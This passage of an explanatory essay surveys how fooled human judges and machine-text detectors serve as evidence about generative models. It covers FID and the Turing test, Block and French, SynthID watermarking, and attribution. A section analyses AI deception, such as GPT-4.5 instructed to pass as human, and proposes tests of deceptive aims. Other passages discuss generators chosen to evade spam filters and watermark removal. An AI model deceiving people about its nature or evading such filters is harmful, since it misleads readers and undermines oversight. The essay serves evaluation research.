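StyleGAN fooled people most often but had by far the worst FID. That figure may be an error, because StyleGAN came second on a related measure that compares Inception-V3's features in a different way and usually gives nearly the same ranking. Even without StyleGAN, WGAN-GP ranked above BEGAN on FID, although people found WGAN-GP's fake faces easier to spot.

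Image size mattered as well. People judging images from another StyleGAN, trained on faces 1,024 pixels wide, were wrong only 27.6 per cent of the time when a setting kept the faces close to the average, at some cost in variety. Without that setting, they were wrong 19.0 per cent of the time. As with top-k sampling of text, discarding unusual outputs made the rest more convincing to people.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, generating 100,000 images with each of 41 models and collecting 207,000 verdicts from more than 1,000 paid participants. The models were trained on four image collections: small pictures of objects, ImageNet photographs, bedrooms and faces. Diffusion models fooled people most often on the first three and did about as well as GANs on faces, yet GANs often had better FID scores.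 Except on the small pictures, no common measure based on Inception-V3 correlated strongly with people's error rates.

Stein and colleagues attribute the problem to what Inception-V3 learned. Its features help it name the main object in a picture, and may capture little of the detail that doesn't affect the name. When the researchers mapped which parts of an image influenced the FID, those parts were usually outside the face in portraits and centred on a single object in bedrooms. A diffusion model could therefore draw a more realistic face or room with little improvement in its FID.

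They also found that lower variety did not explain the diffusion models' lower ranking. On ImageNet, for example, GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although its variety was further from that of the real photographs. People were also not mistaking rare but real images for fakes. The strongest evidence against Inception-V3 is that the same formula gave scores that agreed much better with people's error rates when it used features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied collection of images without category labels.

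Stein and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the Fréchet distance but replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2 in every measure of this kind. The new score still combines realism and variety, with more weight on realism. One diffusion model scored very well at a setting that made its images more convincing but much less varied. The score also can't be used to detect whether a generator is copying its training photographs, because the copies would look perfectly realistic. The researchers searched for copies separately and found exact ones only among the small pictures.

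They chose DINOv2 partly because it agreed with human judges, so a good score is evidence that a generator's images look real to people, but much weaker evidence that they would fool a detector. The judges in these experiments could not see differences in compression or pixel statistics, so a measure chosen to match their judgments could miss those differences too.

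## What a fooled judge or a successful detector is evidence of

Tests with human judges or detectors usually don't provide enough evidence for the conclusions people often draw from them, though these conclusions are sometimes right: that a system which fools judges is capable or deceptive, that a system whose output a detector recognises lacks some ability, or that output which passes a detector is human-like.

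### Fooled judges and capable systems

Turing had good reasons for treating successful imitation as evidence of thought. An interrogator can ask about almost any subject, and follow-up questions make it hard to succeed by reciting. Turing imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Examiners use the same method to find out whether a student understands a subject or has only memorised it. Turing added that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so we have to judge whether other people think by their behaviour.

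ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used for comparison, shows how little a program may need in order to impress people. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it turns a user's sentence into a reply:

1. The program looks for keywords, such as "you" or "father", and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. It splits the sentence using a template attached to that keyword. One template divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
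3. It fits some of the parts into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it finds no keyword, it makes a neutral remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

ELIZA played a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that speakers credit such a partner with knowledge and insight that the speakers themselves have supplied. According to *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), many people who could have known how ELIZA worked still believed that it had feelings or understood them. Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a way to study how people interpret and misinterpret conversations with machines, and never meant to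 build a chatbot. Weizenbaum had already published an article on a board-game program called "How to make a computer appear intelligent".

Turing could have replied that ELIZA's users were not trying to expose it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who were trying to, usually recognised it as a machine. But a more complex program might pass the questioning that exposes ELIZA and still lack intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block thought it odd that whether a machine thinks should depend on how gullible people are.

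Block therefore supposed that someone could define a sensible reply without relying on a judge's opinion, and described an unintelligent machine that always replies sensibly. A large team writes out every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next message, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

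An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. Even for a short Turing test of eight messages, four of them from the interrogator, the machine would need replies to about 10⁶⁰ sequences of questions, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Someone might repair the definition by requiring an intelligent system to avoid this explosion of possibilities, but Block points out that this would make the system's inner workings part of the definition, as he argues they should be. He requires only that those workings not be of a kind that rules out intelligence, and they don't have to resemble a person's.

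Block's argument refutes the definition, but Turing's test can still provide evidence. No real machine can store every reply, so one that answers a wide range of unexpected questions well must be working out many of its answers. The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Block suggests that a machine with a few stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, and small talk would suit such a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so their verdicts are good evidence that GPT-4.5 could keep up a casual conversation in character, but weak evidence about its reasoning.

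Setting new problems and checking the answers tests reasoning more directly, and it avoids penalising a capable system for not seeming human. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail his test for that reason.

### Detectable text without a loss of ability

If a detector recognises nearly all of a system's output, it is tempting to conclude that the system can't write as well as a person. Watermarking shows why this does not follow. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a developer adds to text on purpose, and that a program with the right key can later recognise. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested a watermark called SynthID-Text, which Google then adopted for its Gemini chatbot. It does not alter the model's training, only the way in which the program draws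 each token:

1. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a set of random-looking scores. Every token in the vocabulary gets a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
2. The program draws candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities. A tournament of three rounds starts with eight candidates, some of which may be the same token.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and the program breaks ties at random. The last token left becomes the next one in the text.

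The detector needs the key but not the model. It averages the scores of all the tokens in a text, and the result should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. Over all possible scores, each token in a tournament pair is equally likely to win, so on average every token remains as probable as it was without the watermark.

Suppose, in a simplified case with one round, that the two candidates are different tokens half of the time. The winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time when they differ and half of the time when they are the same. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens will then contain about 125 tokens that score 1, compared with about 100 in an ordinary passage. A detector that flags passages with 117 or more will flag about 1 per cent of ordinary passages and about 89 per cent of watermarked ones. Detection is easier in longer passages. It is harder if the model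 gives one token nearly all the probability at each step, because both candidates will then usually be the same.

Dathathri and colleagues tested the watermark's effect on quality in a live trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. These rates cover only the responses that users chose to rate. In a controlled test with a smaller model, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall significantly either.

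Unlike a watermark detector, an ordinary detector succeeds only because the model has failed to reproduce something in human writing, but the missing feature may have no value. For example, a machine that adds large numbers instantly and never makes a spelling mistake is easy to detect because it does some things better than people.

The objection is much stronger when a model stands in for human subjects, because what matters then is how well it matches human statistics. When Pagan and colleagues' classifier recognised simulated replies by their lack of hostility, it detected a real shortcoming. If 20 per cent of real users reply angrily to a post but only 2 per cent of simulated users do, every simulated reply might be believable by itself, yet an experiment on how anger spreads would probably give the wrong result. Researchers still need to know which differences the detector used. Watermarking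 the simulated replies could let a detector recognise them all, but it wouldn't change the share of angry replies.

### Exposing a machine by its associations

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argued that the right questions could expose any machine that had not experienced the world as people do. In his version of the test, the interrogator uses statistics. Before the test, she asks a group of people the questions and averages their answers. She then asks the human and the machine the same questions, and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the averages is the human.

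Some of the questions are timed. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after an unrelated word, so the interrogator can time each candidate's responses to many such pairs. Other questions ask for ratings from 0 to 10, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. French expects people to dislike the cereal name, which recalls "ugh" and "blob", and to find the bear's name plausible because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator can also use ordinary words, asking for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons.

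No programmer could list the answers in advance, because there are too many possible combinations. French argues that people's answers come from a network of associations built up over a lifetime and shaped in part by the human body. A being with eyes on its knees would have quite different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded hallways. French (2000) later argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that typed questions could therefore reveal even physical differences between the candidates.

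*Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) is a reply to French. One reason to doubt French's conclusion is that people write about experiences such as hiding in leaves and giving toys silly names, so a language model can learn many of these associations from text without having had the experiences. In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, judges were no more suspicious of the best version of GPT-3 than of people.

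The interrogator's rule also has a statistical weakness, because it favours the candidate closest to the average and most people are not average. If a person's ratings typically differ from the group's averages by 2 points and a machine's by only 1, the machine will almost certainly be closer over 50 questions, and the interrogator will pick it as the human. Judges of StyleGAN2's faces made a similar mistake when they took unusually typical faces for real ones. A better rule would also use how far individuals normally differ from the averages and treat a candidate that differs too little as suspicious.

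Even with a better rule, the questions would not test intelligence in general. French illustrates this with an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers on the island decide that a machine can certainly fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fly, but they would fail this test. French agrees with Turing that a machine that passed the imitation test would be intelligent, but he thinks failing proves little. He thinks intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations, for example to make analogies, but that the network doesn't have to be a human one. He later argued in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

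Testing intelligent people from another culture would help show whether a low score reflects a lack of intelligence or only a different history. French leaves them out by assuming that the interrogator, the people she polls and the human candidate all share a culture. If outsiders scored as badly as the machine, the questions would be measuring history. If the outsiders could pick up the local associations from a few examples and the machine could not, that would be some evidence that the machine is weak at learning.

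### When a failed detector is evidence of likeness

A detector may fail to separate a system's output from human text because the two overlap too much for any detector to do better, or because it relies on the wrong features. GPTZero did poorly on ELIZA, and some detectors rated high-temperature nonsense as more human than human writing, although the output wasn't especially human-like in either case.

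Two measures can also disagree about the same conversations. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, the most convincing GPT-4 witness wrote messages about as predictable as people's. Its messages still had a higher average curvature than people's, as did those of every other machine witness. Someone who measured only predictability might have concluded that this witness wrote like a person.

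A watermarked text could be even more misleading, because it might pass every detector that lacks the key while a program with the key could identify it easily. But Dathathri and colleagues report that edits and paraphrasing weaken a watermark, so its absence does not show that a person wrote the text.

Some of a detector's failures should count as evidence, because otherwise no result could support the claim that a system writes like people. A failure is good evidence if the detector had a real chance of succeeding. Researchers should train it on many examples of that system's output and test it on output that nobody has selected.

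Researchers can check a detector's sensitivity by planting a known difference. They might edit half of a collection of human texts so that one common word appears slightly more often, then train the same kind of detector to tell the edited texts from the rest. If it finds the planted difference but can't separate machine text from human text, a difference of that kind and size is probably absent. If it misses the planted difference, its failure to separate machine text from human text is only weak evidence that the two are alike.

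The number of test items also matters. A detector that is right on 100 of 200 items could have a true accuracy of about 57 per cent, which would mean a total variation distance of at least 0.14. The results of even a much larger test would apply only to texts of the length tested.

### Fooled judges and deception

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* describes the Turing test partly as a measure of whether models can deceive people into thinking they are human. Turing's game does involve deception, since the man may lie about the length of his hair and Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. But judges can be wrong without anyone trying to mislead them, and being wrong about who produced a text is different from being wrong about what it says.

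A reader who thinks that a journalist wrote a model's accurate article is wrong about its source but not its content. A reader who accepts an invented statistic in an article labelled as AI-generated knows the source but is wrong about the content. The call to New Hampshire voters in President Biden's cloned voice could cause both mistakes, by making them think that he was speaking and that he wanted them not to vote. ELIZA's users could know that they were typing to a program and still wrongly believe that it understood them.

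A false belief about who wrote a text does not show that the model aimed to deceive anyone. In Sears and Weisberg's study of short stories, the researchers sometimes told readers that a person had written ChatGPT's stories. The researchers, not ChatGPT, misled the readers who believed this. When a detector wrongly flags a student's essay, a teacher may believe that a machine wrote it, though nobody intended that mistake. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to pass as human in their test. Its success shows that it could follow that instruction, but not that it would mislead anyone without one.

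To test whether a system aims to mislead, researchers could change what a misleading answer would achieve and see whether the system's answers change too. With Turing's arithmetic questions, for example, a machine with a faulty circuit would give wrong sums whoever was asking. If a machine made mistakes only when a correct answer would reveal that it was a machine, its errors would depend on their effect. The researchers would then have to repeat the test without any instruction to pass as human, because the aim might be the prompt writer's.

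Someone who sends money to a caller with a cloned voice loses just as much whether or not the program had an aim. Misleading output can also come from selection, as with Jakesch and colleagues' profiles. It therefore makes sense to measure harm by counting false beliefs, regardless of aims. Aims matter more for predicting what a system will do in a new situation, where nobody has told it to mislead people or selected its most misleading output.

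### Whose verdict counts

An attempt to deceive succeeds if its target comes to hold the intended false belief. GPTZero identified most of the machines in Jones and Bergen's transcripts, but the interrogators who had taken GPT-4.5 for a person were still mistaken. A text that gets past a detector has not deceived a reader who immediately recognises it as machine-generated. Researchers should therefore test people like the intended targets, in similar circumstances. Crowd workers are a poor substitute for experienced editors, and judges who know that half of the recordings are fake are a poor substitute for someone who answers the phone and hears a relative's voice.

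A judge's verdict in an experiment may be a guess rather than a belief. A judge who sees no difference but has to choose will call the machine human about half the time. Guessing cannot explain all of GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, because if guesses split evenly, at least 46 per cent of the verdicts must have come from interrogators who were inclined to think it was the human. Researchers can learn more about what judges believe by recording their confidence, letting them answer "don't know", or observing what they do next.

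Sometimes the intended audience is a detector. If a social media platform filters posts automatically, a spammer first has to get past the filter, whatever people would think of the post. A filter has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so "deceiving" it just means getting it to misclassify the post. The relevant test is whether the post passes the filter at the threshold the platform uses.

If the spammer also needs to convince readers, a post must both pass the filter and fool a reader. Suppose generator A fools 70 per cent of readers, but the filter blocks 90 per cent of its posts. Generator B fools only 50 per cent of readers, but the filter blocks 40 per cent of its posts. If a post's chance of passing the filter is unrelated to its chance of fooling a reader, 7 per cent of A's posts will do both, compared with 30 per cent of B's. GPT-2's top-k text fooled trained readers most often, but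 it would have been a poor choice against a platform that used Ippolito and colleagues' classifier.

### From a suspicious text to a broken rule

A school or publisher usually wants to know more than whether a text resembles machine output. Schnell separates four questions:

- **Distinguishability:** can anyone tell the machine's behaviour from a person's?
- **Attribution:** which source or process best explains this particular text?
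- **Authentication:** what evidence connects this work to this person?
- **Compliance:** did the person produce it under the permitted conditions?

Knowing who wrote an essay does not settle whether the student broke the rules. A student may have written it and still used forbidden help, or may have used a grammar tool that the rules allow. Schnell argues that a detector can contribute evidence about whether machine and human text can be told apart, and perhaps about who or what wrote a text, but style alone cannot establish the text's whole history.

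The doubts at each step add up. Suppose a teacher is 90 per cent sure that a model wrote part of an essay. If it did, the teacher is 90 per cent sure that the student, rather than someone who helped with the essay, used the model. If the student did use it, the teacher is 80 per cent sure that this broke the rules. The probability that the student broke the rules by using a model is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent.

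The detector's developer and the school may also define "AI-written" differently. If the developer counted human drafts as AI-written when a model had corrected them, and the school allows such corrections, the detector can be right by the developer's definition and still flag students who followed the rules.

Other kinds of evidence can answer more of these questions, but each has limits. A SynthID watermark is evidence that the output came from a model that uses SynthID, but it does not identify the user, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to forge or remove watermarks. A developer can also attach a digitally signed record of how a file was made, but Schnell notes that a valid signature does not guarantee that the record is true or complete.

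Neither label fits Schnell's own article. GPT-5.6 Pro connected the original question to statistical decision theory and wrote parts of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, corrected errors and rewrote most sections. Readers know this because Schnell described the process in the article. No detector could have identified this division of work from the finished text.

The following table matches each claim to a test that bears on it:

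| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| People cannot tell the system from a person | Judges' sensitivity and lean on unselected output, including judges who can ask questions |
| The system can do a particular task | Its results on new examples of that task |
| The system can stand in for human subjects | A comparison with real people on the behaviour under study, including how much people vary |
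| The output is statistically close to human output | Several detectors trained on this generator's output, with a check that they can find small planted differences |
| A model produced this text | A detector with known error rates on similar texts, combined with the base rate, or a watermark |
| This person wrote this text | Drafts, editing history, supervised writing or questions about the work |
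| This person broke the rules | The rules themselves, and evidence of what help the person used |
| The output misled people about its source | What the intended audience believes about who or what produced it |
| The output misled people about its content | What the intended audience believes about the facts after reading or hearing it |
| The output evaded an automatic filter | The filter's verdict at its working threshold |
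| The system aims to deceive | Whether its misleading answers depend on what they would achieve, with and without instructions to mislead |
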